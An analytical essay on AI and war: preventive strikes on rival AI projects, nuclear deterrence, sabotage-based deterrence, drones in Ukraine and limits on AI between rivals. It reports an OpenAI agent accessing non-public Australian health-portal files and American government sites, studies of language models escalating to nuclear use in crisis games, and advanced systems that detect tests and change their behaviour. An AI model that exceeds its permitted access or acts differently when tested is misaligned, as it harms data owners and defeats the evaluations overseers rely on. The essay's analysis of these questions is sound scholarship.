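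A rival also has to act early, because once the AI system works it will be too late. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might try a limited attack with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the other side would not dare to escalate. They cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly started fighting, though players have much less to lose than governments do.

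A country could race without much danger of attack if its rivals had not noticed how important superintelligence was, but then it would have little need to hurry. It could try to hide its project, but rivals could watch its electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Rivals might also hold off attacking because they thought they could win the race themselves, but that would require a close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

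If spies can steal a country's AI work, its rivals will keep up and its lead will disappear. Tighter security can prevent this, but it gives rivals a stronger reason to attack, and a project concentrated in a few guarded places is easier to destroy in one strike.

To see how strong these reasons would have to be, suppose a government thinks its rival's project has a 50 per cent chance of giving the rival complete dominance. An attack would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 10 per cent chance of causing nuclear war. If the government considers domination as bad as nuclear war, it attacks, because attacking lowers the chance of catastrophe from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent. If it considers domination only a tenth as bad, it waits, because the expected harm from waiting is equivalent to a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, compared with about 12 per cent for attacking.

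The argument for attacking first is sound only if three premises all hold. AI has to promise a decisive advantage, the state falling behind has to realise this in time, and an attack has to work well enough to justify the danger.

### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

The most important premise is that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Fearon disputes this at length in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AI made one country vastly richer, that country could not safely conquer a nuclear power.

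To attack a nuclear-armed rival without risking retaliation, a state would first have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or else build an almost perfect defence against them. A strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores of weapons, and hit them all at about the same time. If there were 200 targets, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 13 per cent, and on average two would survive. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation, so even a brilliant AI would struggle to estimate the odds. The defender could make the strike harder by adding decoys and moving its weapons at random.

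A cyberattack is a more serious possibility because it could disable many weapons at once, so the chances would no longer be independent. Fearon answers that countries can disconnect their launch systems more thoroughly from outside networks and send orders using random codes printed on paper. He also expects most cyber damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target country recovered.

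A perfect missile defence seems even harder to build, and it would not stop bombs that arrive by other routes. Smugglers move large amounts of drugs across borders, and a frightened government might hide small nuclear bombs in an enemy's country in similar ways. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, countries could keep their missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where enemy ships and submarines could not follow them.

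Fearon admits that his argument fails if AI can do anything at all, such as control leaders' minds. He considers that fanciful and says nobody could plan against it anyway. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Weisiger argues that an AI might find the best available gamble in a war, but it would still be a gamble, and that nuclear weapons will remain easier to hide than to find.

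The argument is persuasive for well-prepared nuclear powers, but it depends on timing. Digging shelters and building submarines takes years, so if AI improved much faster, a country might be vulnerable until its countermeasures were ready. The argument also does not apply to the many countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. A deterrent that protects a state from conquest may not protect its trade or its influence abroad. Fearon himself expects that AI could help a country seize marginal land that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war to keep.

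If he is right, the incentive to attack is much weaker. In the example above, a government that lowered its estimate of the rival's chance of dominance from 50 to 10 per cent would do better to wait, even if it thought being dominated was as bad as nuclear war.

But leaders might not believe him. Weisiger thinks preventive war is unlikely unless governments believe exaggerated claims about AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. American technology executives and advocates of a race therefore take a risk when they promise lasting military supremacy, because foreign governments can read those promises too.

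### Would a rival see it coming, and could it stop it?

A rival can act only if it notices the danger early enough. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, who wrote the OscarD essay discussed earlier, says he thinks the risk of an attack is greatest if the AI transition takes months to years. If AI improved faster than that, China might not notice an American breakthrough in time, and if it improved more slowly, China could probably keep up and would have no need to attack.

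China might also see the technology and draw a different conclusion from it. Even if spies report what a laboratory has built, nobody can know how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power. According to Delaney, more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and try to put it to use faster. In that case, they would want to steal from American laboratories rather than bomb them.

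An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power lines or researchers. Data centres are large, easy to find and hard to protect. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States, although it was not trying to slow down an AI race.

Stopping a whole country's AI development would be much harder. The files that contain a trained model are easy to copy, and the people who know how to build one could move elsewhere. Chips take longer to replace, so an attack on data centres could cause a serious delay. But the attacker would have to use that time to catch up or reach an agreement. Otherwise it would soon face the same problem again, as Israel did with Iran.

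Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, considered three ways such a war might start and judged the probability low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes the factors they examined. A preventive attack becomes more likely if leaders expect a large and rapid shift in power, think force would stop it at an acceptable cost, and believe that conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Powell's model covers the size of the shift and the cost of fighting, but it assumes that the rival will demand as much as it can once it is stronger. That need not be true, since even a country certain to win a war might decide that subduing China was not worth the trouble.

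Clark points out that informing governments about AI's potential could make war more likely because, in the RAND analysis, attacks are most likely if leaders believe that AI will transform the world. He does not think this settles whether to tell them, since a government unaware of the danger would take no precautions against it.

Burdette and Demelash think a country is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it first. Powell's condition suggests one reason. A country that already has AGI may have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 50 per cent chance once its rival catches up, so it has a lot to lose by waiting. It can also attack from a position of strength, which a country that is behind cannot do.

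Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Some prominent people wanted it to use its advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. In 1950 the US Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he spoke openly about bombing Soviet nuclear sites, and President Harry Truman publicly rejected preventive war the same month. The United States held back partly because it had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. This restraint is somewhat reassuring about AI, but a country that alone had superintelligence might not face a comparable threat.

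### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that rivals would want to attack, and propose using that fact to keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Any state considering an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project and, if the threat is credible, would not try.

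The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains why rivals would threaten sabotage. A country that builds superintelligence could threaten its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and the system could threaten everyone if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have reason to interfere in either case, perhaps with cyberattacks that ruin a training run. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will end up in this situation anyway, and they want governments to make it more stable.

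The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone will know has happened. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes the project, with incomplete intelligence. Its threat is worthless if it waits too long, but if it acts too soon, it may start a conflict over a system that was never going to be dangerous.

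Delaney breaks the prediction into separate claims and estimates the probability of each. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

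These numbers are personal judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. If each were 80 per cent, the total would be 51 per cent, and if each were 50 per cent, about 13 per cent. The claims are also connected, as Delaney acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. His estimate is still a useful check on confident predictions that the deterrent will work or that it will fail, since it works only if every step succeeds.

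### Visibility, red lines and escalation

Critics doubt that governments could see each other's projects well enough for deterrence by sabotage to work. An unexpected improvement in algorithms might make an ordinary data centre dangerous without any visible change. Supporters can reply that American companies probably can't keep Chinese spies out, and that progress so far has been fairly steady. But this reply depends on poor security, and Delaney notes that people who favour this kind of deterrence might want laboratories to stop short of the strongest protection so that rivals can see inside. Weaker protection would also help thieves copy a model.

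Another objection is that no obvious event would justify an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI research can become automated gradually, and a country could keep adding chips without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war. States that seize small pieces of land likewise rely on their rivals' reluctance to go to war over any one of them. Delaney replies that a threat can deter without a clear red line. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more if it knew that no NATO country ever would. Mueller adds that a precise red line shows an opponent how far it can safely go.

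Vague threats are easier to make but also easier to misread. American officials might dismiss Chinese warnings as bluff, particularly since China has often issued "final warnings" and then done little. China could show it was serious by starting with small cyberattacks and gradually doing more damage. Like the mobilisations in Fearon's account, those attacks could themselves start a war.

Escalation is the most serious objection. AI infrastructure supports much of the economy and increasingly the armed forces, so an attack meant to slow research could look like the start of a larger war. No two nuclear powers have yet fought a major war directly against each other, and missile strikes on American or Chinese soil would break with that record. Supporters expect both sides to prefer negotiation once the danger is obvious, especially if China offered to limit its own AI development. Delaney thinks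 that is plausible but warns that American leaders might refuse to back down for fear of looking weak.

Covert sabotage might avoid some of this danger, because the victim would not be sure whom to blame. But that uncertainty also makes attacks harder to deter. Mueller points out that a threat to retaliate in kind may not work against a country that is losing the race, since it might willingly sacrifice its own AI industry to cripple a stronger one. The victim would have to threaten something worse, and its rival might not believe it would carry out such a threat over a damaged data centre. A government might also mistake a technical failure for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent country.

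Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such criticism that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If that is right, rejecting the theory would not remove the threat of sabotage, and governments would do better to prepare for it. This is a good reply to people who think that states will leave each other alone. It does less to show that the resulting stand-off would be stable, because rivals who are willing to attack may misjudge when to do it.

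### Protecting data centres or leaving them exposed

The disagreement affects where companies build data centres and how well they guard them. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development across many well-protected sites, so that an enemy is less likely to stop it with a few strikes. Deterrence by sabotage, however, requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, because rivals cannot restrain a country by threatening projects they are unable to damage. Delaney suggests that supporters of deterrence should want data centres far from military bases and cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

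Hardening data centres also creates a risk during construction, because a rival that sees a country moving them underground may conclude that it has to attack before the work is finished. In Powell's terms, construction lowers the rival's future chance of success, and the risk of attack is greater if the work is done quickly.

Other proposals try to reduce the motive for an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. If countries knew they could survive being second, they would have less reason to attack whoever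 was first. Fearon's measures for protecting nuclear weapons serve the same purpose, and a government can take most of them whether or not it believes superintelligence is near.

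## How military AI changes fighting over territory

No country has yet attacked another to stop it from building advanced AI, but armies already use AI in wars over land, mainly to steer drones and find targets in video. These uses could change how often governments fight over territory and how far the fighting spreads. Most of the battlefield evidence comes from Ukraine.

### Fighting with fewer soldiers

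Leaders who expect few casualties may find a war easier to start. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, state A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war and would suffer losses equal to 0.1 of the disputed land's value, so it will accept any share of the land above 0.5. If machines replaced most of its soldiers and cut those losses to 0.02, it would demand at least 0.58 of the land. For an elected government, some of the losses are political, so how far they fall depends largely on whether voters object less when machines do the fighting.

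Polls suggest that Americans are more willing to support military action when it is carried out by drones. In June 2014, 56 per cent favoured drone strikes on the Islamic State and 43 per cent favoured strikes by manned aircraft. In a September poll, 39 per cent favoured sending ground troops. But respondents may imagine a different mission for each option.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, showed each American participant one of three mock news stories about a planned US attack. The stories were identical except that the attack would be carried out by a drone, a piloted aircraft or ground troops. In their first experiment, on a representative sample, drone attacks won more support than ground attacks but about the same as piloted air strikes. The advantage over ground troops was moderate, about as large as the effect of telling people that an attack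 was likely to succeed. In another experiment, drones did not make people willing to back missions with little chance of success.

Even this moderate estimate may be too high. People who read that the government has chosen drones may assume that the mission would be especially dangerous for soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the design in three experiments, but told people that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support was then about the same whether the mission used drones or ground troops.

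We can learn little about wars of conquest from these experiments. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that most experiments in this field survey Americans and often describe the targets as terrorists, which may raise approval. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation published by RAND, is more relevant because its author asked Russians about a military intervention abroad. Using robots had no significant effect on their support, while moral arguments had the largest effect.

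Public opinion may also matter less in the countries most likely to seize land. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of dead and wounded, partly by paying recruits large bonuses. For a government like Russia's, replacing soldiers with machines would mainly save money and manpower.

Automation might also protect armies from blame. In three experiments on a representative American sample, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (*The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, 2025) found that people blamed a drone's operator less for killing civilians by mistake if the drone was more autonomous. People may instead blame the politicians who sent the drone.

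Drones can also make a crisis less dangerous, because nobody dies when an enemy shoots one down. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), national security professionals played through a crisis in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The results suggested that losing a drone leads to a more restrained response. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

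*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes that drones make the use of force more frequent but less likely to grow into a larger war. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports Lin-Greenberg's warning that leaders who think of drones as cheap may start more confrontations, one of which could still escalate.

### Attack and defence in Ukraine

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small aircraft that carries explosives and a camera. A pilot several kilometres away watches the video and flies the drone into a vehicle or a trench. Jamming often breaks the radio link in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. With automated guidance, the pilot chooses the target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails.

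Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that automated guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. The success rates are hard to check because they come largely from people who build or use the drones. Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia processors that recognise targets in the final approach, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Ukraine's Avengers system searches drone video and was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in September 2024. Neither army had fielded fully autonomous swarms when Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

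Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's attack drones failed to reach their targets. Pilots steered most of these drones for the whole flight, so their damage estimate shows how important drones are but not how much automated guidance adds. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, an alternative to automated guidance that needs no AI and can't be jammed.

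Drones have made it very difficult to advance with tanks. Both armies in Ukraine use drones to watch the ground for many kilometres on either side of the front, so each can usually see a column of vehicles coming and attack it before it arrives. Russia increasingly sends a few soldiers at a time, on foot or on motorcycles. Analysts at CSIS calculated in June 2025 that Russian forces in the Kharkiv region were advancing about 50 metres a day, and that Russia had taken less than 1 per cent of Ukraine since January 2024.

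Mines, artillery and trenches also contribute to the slow pace. Mines did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, when both sides had far fewer drones.

The advantage could also shift again. Both armies have responded to drones with jammers and with nets over roads and positions, and Weisiger expects any weapon that proves decisive to become the enemy's main target. An army would then need a constant supply of new machines, so factory output could limit that army more than its algorithms. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. They also report a 2026 RAND assessment that cheap uncrewed weapons could favour the countries able to build the most of them. An attacker with enough drones might wear down a defence that would stop a smaller number.

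Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between armies that use it well and armies that don't. In 2020 Azerbaijan used drones to destroy much of Armenia's air defence and armour, and recovered large areas in and around Nagorno-Karabakh in six weeks. The Armenian side had few ways to stop small drones. AI may therefore slow wars between well-prepared armies while making a weak neighbour easier to defeat.

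### Seizing land and holding it

Taking land by surprise does not ensure that an army can keep it. On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, where conscripts and border guards held a thin line. The Ukrainians jammed Russian drones and radios, and within about a week they claimed to control 1,000 square kilometres. Russian drones, including fibre-optic ones, later made the main supply road extremely dangerous, and by the end of March 2025 Ukraine had lost nearly all the ground it had taken.

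The fighting in Kursk suggests that drones make it hard to hold seized land if the victim is willing to fight and can reach the supply lines. But an attacker who has time to dig in can use them to keep the victim out. In the earlier example of a fait accompli, B held 0.45 of the disputed land and war was worth 0.3 to it, so A could grab up to 0.15 without provoking a war. If A's drones, once in place, raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75, war is worth only 0.15 to B, and A can grab up to 0.3.

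A technology that favours defenders can also help an aggressor that seizes territory quickly and then defends it. The outcome depends mostly on whose drones are within range first. A state could protect an uninhabited island or a stretch of empty border with sensors and armed drones, which would remove many of the easy targets for a land grab.

A machine garrison may deter less than a human one. Since 1999 the Philippines has kept a few marines on a rusting warship that it deliberately ran aground on Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea that China also claims. China could probably take the ship, but it might have to kill Filipinos, and the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States. If the Philippines replaced the marines with machines, China could seize the reef without killing anyone. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that the response would then be milder, which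 would lower the risk of a large war but make the seizure more tempting.

Large conquests across water look harder than before. Ukraine has almost no navy, but it used missiles and explosive drone boats to push most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast. American commanders hope to defend Taiwan in a similar way, with thousands of drones in the strait. An invasion fleet is large, slow and easy to see, but a blockade from farther away would be harder to counter.

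Even a complete victory leaves the winner with people to govern. Weisiger points out that the United States had overwhelming military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. He thinks AI propaganda might make occupied people more stubborn, because they would learn to distrust any message that suited the occupier.

### Judging who would win

The result of the last war is a poor guide to who would win the next one if both armies keep rewriting their software. Two drones that look identical may differ greatly in how well they find targets, and an army can change its drones' performance overnight with an update. Foreign observers can count tanks but can't assess software that way, so Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to disagree about who is stronger. Fearon identifies such disagreement as one of the causes of war.

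Cyberattacks add to the problem because a country might go to war without knowing that its enemy has already broken into its systems. The enemy could not prove its advantage beforehand without prompting the victim to repair the weakness. Japan had a similar reason to hide its plans from Russia in 1904.

Rendall and colleagues also describe how AI could reduce misjudgement. It can search far more intelligence than human analysts can, and it may be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that mislead leaders.

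The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that accurate counts of troops and weapons are not enough to predict how a war will go. Western agencies knew roughly how many troops and tanks Russia had, and many analysts expected Kyiv to fall within days. They misjudged Russian planning and the Ukrainians' will to fight, which are hard to estimate from photographs. AI might have noticed signs that Russia's army was badly prepared, but leaders would still have had to take those signs seriously.

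AI can also be wrong, and an enemy can deceive it. Rendall and colleagues worry about leaders having to make sense of huge amounts of AI-generated data, some of it false, in a hurry. Kempkey and colleagues add that fake videos could show a provocation that never happened and leave little time to check it.

Combat gives rivals some shared evidence of how weapons perform, since every army can watch what drones do in Ukraine. But Kempkey and colleagues report that the war has cut the time needed to develop new weapons from years to months, so the evidence goes out of date quickly. Rivals are probably most likely to disagree about who would win when a technology is new and nobody has used it against a capable opponent.

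### Language models in simulated crises

Speed worries many analysts because leaders have often needed time to discover that an alarm was false. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. People had to examine each one before they could rule it out. If AI shortens the time between a warning and an attack, they may have less chance to do so. A government might also turn to AI for advice because a crisis is moving too fast for its own staff.

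Researchers have begun testing what advice language models would give in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which five models took part in a simulated 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. The scenarios included competition over resources and fear of a first strike. Each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, but did not have to follow them.

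| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages appear to rest on only 14 performances by each model, counting both copies in the game it played against itself. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last column happened because the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. In 95 per cent of games, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals, which is a much lower threshold than using the weapons.

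No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. In a dispute over land, a government that followed such advice would never offer a compromise that both sides preferred to war. Threats also provoked further escalation more often than they made the opponent give way.

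Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the scenario.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much milder results by asking for a single recommendation instead of staging a contest. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team made real countries the decision-makers. Eight models from American and Chinese developers gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23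 per cent. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of such games. That is still far below the rates Payne found. His games also had winners and losers and an opponent that fought back, which may have encouraged the models to take risks.

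The models were not very consistent either. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in strategy, since some countries openly threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

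A model's advice can also depend on the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models played a country competing with a neighbour for a fictional resource called oranium. Only the models' country had nuclear weapons. The scenario stayed the same while the language of the instructions varied, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

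Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people playing the same scenarios. In a 2024 study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) reports a smaller difference. Models and human players both chose harsher actions in the second round of a simulated crisis than in the first, and the humans' choices fell somewhere in the middle of the models' range. People also escalate in games where nobody gets hurt, so the models' behaviour may partly result from the scenario being a game.

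Such games are poor predictors of a real war. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. An army would also use its own instructions and data, and its officers could reject the model's advice. The experiments are better evidence that the advice can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on it.

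### Human control of nuclear launch

By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

These promises still allow AI to influence a launch. It could identify which radar signals look like missiles, estimate the damage and draft the options. A president with only a few minutes to decide might approve whatever the system recommends.

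Governments also have reasons to automate more of their nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, the system still needed a few officers in a bunker to order the launch. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Experiments cited by Payne suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. A government could therefore gain from handing the decision to a machine, as long as its enemies never tested the threat.

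### From small wars to a great-power war

Most wars over territory do not begin between great powers, but great powers can join them. Kempkey and colleagues treat that risk as the product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the crisis fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 smaller wars start in a decade and great powers take opposite sides in 20 per cent of them. If 10 per cent of those produce a dangerous confrontation and diplomacy fails in 5 per cent of the confrontations, the risk of a great-power war is about 1 per cent per decade. If AI left less time for diplomacy, and diplomacy failed in 10 per cent of confrontations as a result, the risk would double to about 2 per cent.

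The South China Sea is one of the most worrying cases because a clash at Second Thomas Shoal could bring in the United States through its treaty with the Philippines. India and Pakistan now also have the backing of rival great powers. Autonomous weapons could hit a great power's forces by mistake, and shared surveillance could draw outside governments deeper into a war.

The strongest evidence against this argument is that the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of wars during the Cold War, and none became a direct war between them. A great power can compete with its rival by supporting a local army instead of fighting the rival openly. Russia did this in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the danger of a clash with NATO grew much more after Russia invaded openly in 2022.

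Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders contained real dangers, often narrowly. These leaders had hours to decide, direct lines of communication and some distance from the armies they supported, and AI could weaken these protections. The absence of a superpower war is also consistent with a fair amount of risk. If each of 40 such wars had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance that none did.

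Their estimates are weak, as they largely acknowledge. They judge whether AI raises or lowers each part of the risk, but not by how much, so a "likely" increase could be tiny. Some causes appear in more than one of their pathways, so they could be counting the same danger twice. They assume that advanced AI spreads to smaller states and armed groups, and they do not estimate the risk of great-power war from other causes. They are fairly confident that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up the development of military AI, but they think this may raise the risk of great-power war only modestly.

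## National sovereignty and agreements to control AI

Governments could reduce several of these dangers by agreeing on limits, such as a cap on the size of AI systems or a ban on letting software launch missiles. Each government would have to enforce the limits at home and check whether its rivals were doing the same. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes stop companies in one country from cutting corners to beat each other, but that it is much harder to stop sovereign states from doing so.

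### Powers at home and abroad

A sovereign government can require a laboratory on its territory to apply for a licence, send inspectors into its buildings, seize its computers or close it. It needs a law that allows these steps, and in many countries a court's approval, but not another state's consent. It cannot take these steps abroad on its own authority. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The same judgment left states fairly free to pass laws about conduct abroad. A government can therefore forbid something a foreign laboratory does, but it can enforce the ban only against people, money or business within its reach.

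The United States has most of the leading AI laboratories, but its federal government has used little of its power over them. No federal law requires a licence to train a powerful model. In October 2023 President Biden used a Cold War law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is 1 million dollars per violation, which is trivial for these companies.

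China requires more before a product's release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering most chatbots to the public, and officials check the chatbots' answers for political content as well as safety. By March 2025 the agency had registered 346 services. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. However, officials can give companies informal instructions, and courts rarely restrain officials, so the Chinese government could probably halt a laboratory faster than the US government could.

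The European Union has few leading AI developers but about 450 million consumers. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative there. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

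A company can avoid most of this by staying out of the EU market. Meta withheld a model from the EU in July 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Act also exempts military uses and most research before release, so it barely applies to a model that an American company runs only internally. The EU depends on American chips, and in August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

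### The Australian portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The government later said the agent had breached a health data portal, according to VOA.

Australia had full power over the portal. Officials could take it offline, repair the weakness, study the access records and warn the people whose data it held. They could also stop government departments from using OpenAI's products, as they did with DeepSeek's in February 2025, or propose a law requiring AI companies with Australian customers to report such incidents. But without help from OpenAI or the American authorities, they could not enter OpenAI's offices in California, copy the agent's records, question the company's engineers or stop it from running the agent again.

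Criminal law would probably not have helped much. Australia's Criminal Code forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, and it covers acts abroad that have effects in Australia. But a prosecutor has to show that a person meant to obtain the access and knew it was unauthorised, and an engineer who gave the agent a different task may not have intended any such access. A 2024 agreement lets Australian investigators order data directly from American service providers, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the basic offence carries a maximum of two.

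Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into several American government websites. The US government had the legal authority to investigate OpenAI, and Australia could at least ask a close ally for answers. If the victim had been China, it would have had much less chance of getting answers and more reason to suspect that the US government had sent the agent.

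### What a limit between rivals would need

An agreement has to define what it limits. A cap on the number of operations used in training is easy to state, but a newer model can be more dangerous than an older one that took ten times as much computing. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem. A limit on dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, would be closer to what governments fear. But it would depend on tests, and Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

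The parties also need a way to verify that the others comply, and a penalty large enough to deter cheating. Suppose a country would gain 10 from undetected cheating, but inspectors would catch it with probability q, and it would then face a penalty P. On average, the country gains from cheating if (1 − q) × 10 is greater than q × P. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to be at least 10. If they catch 90 per cent, a penalty of about 1.1 is enough. Good inspection can therefore make up for weak punishment, which is useful because nobody can easily punish the United States or China.

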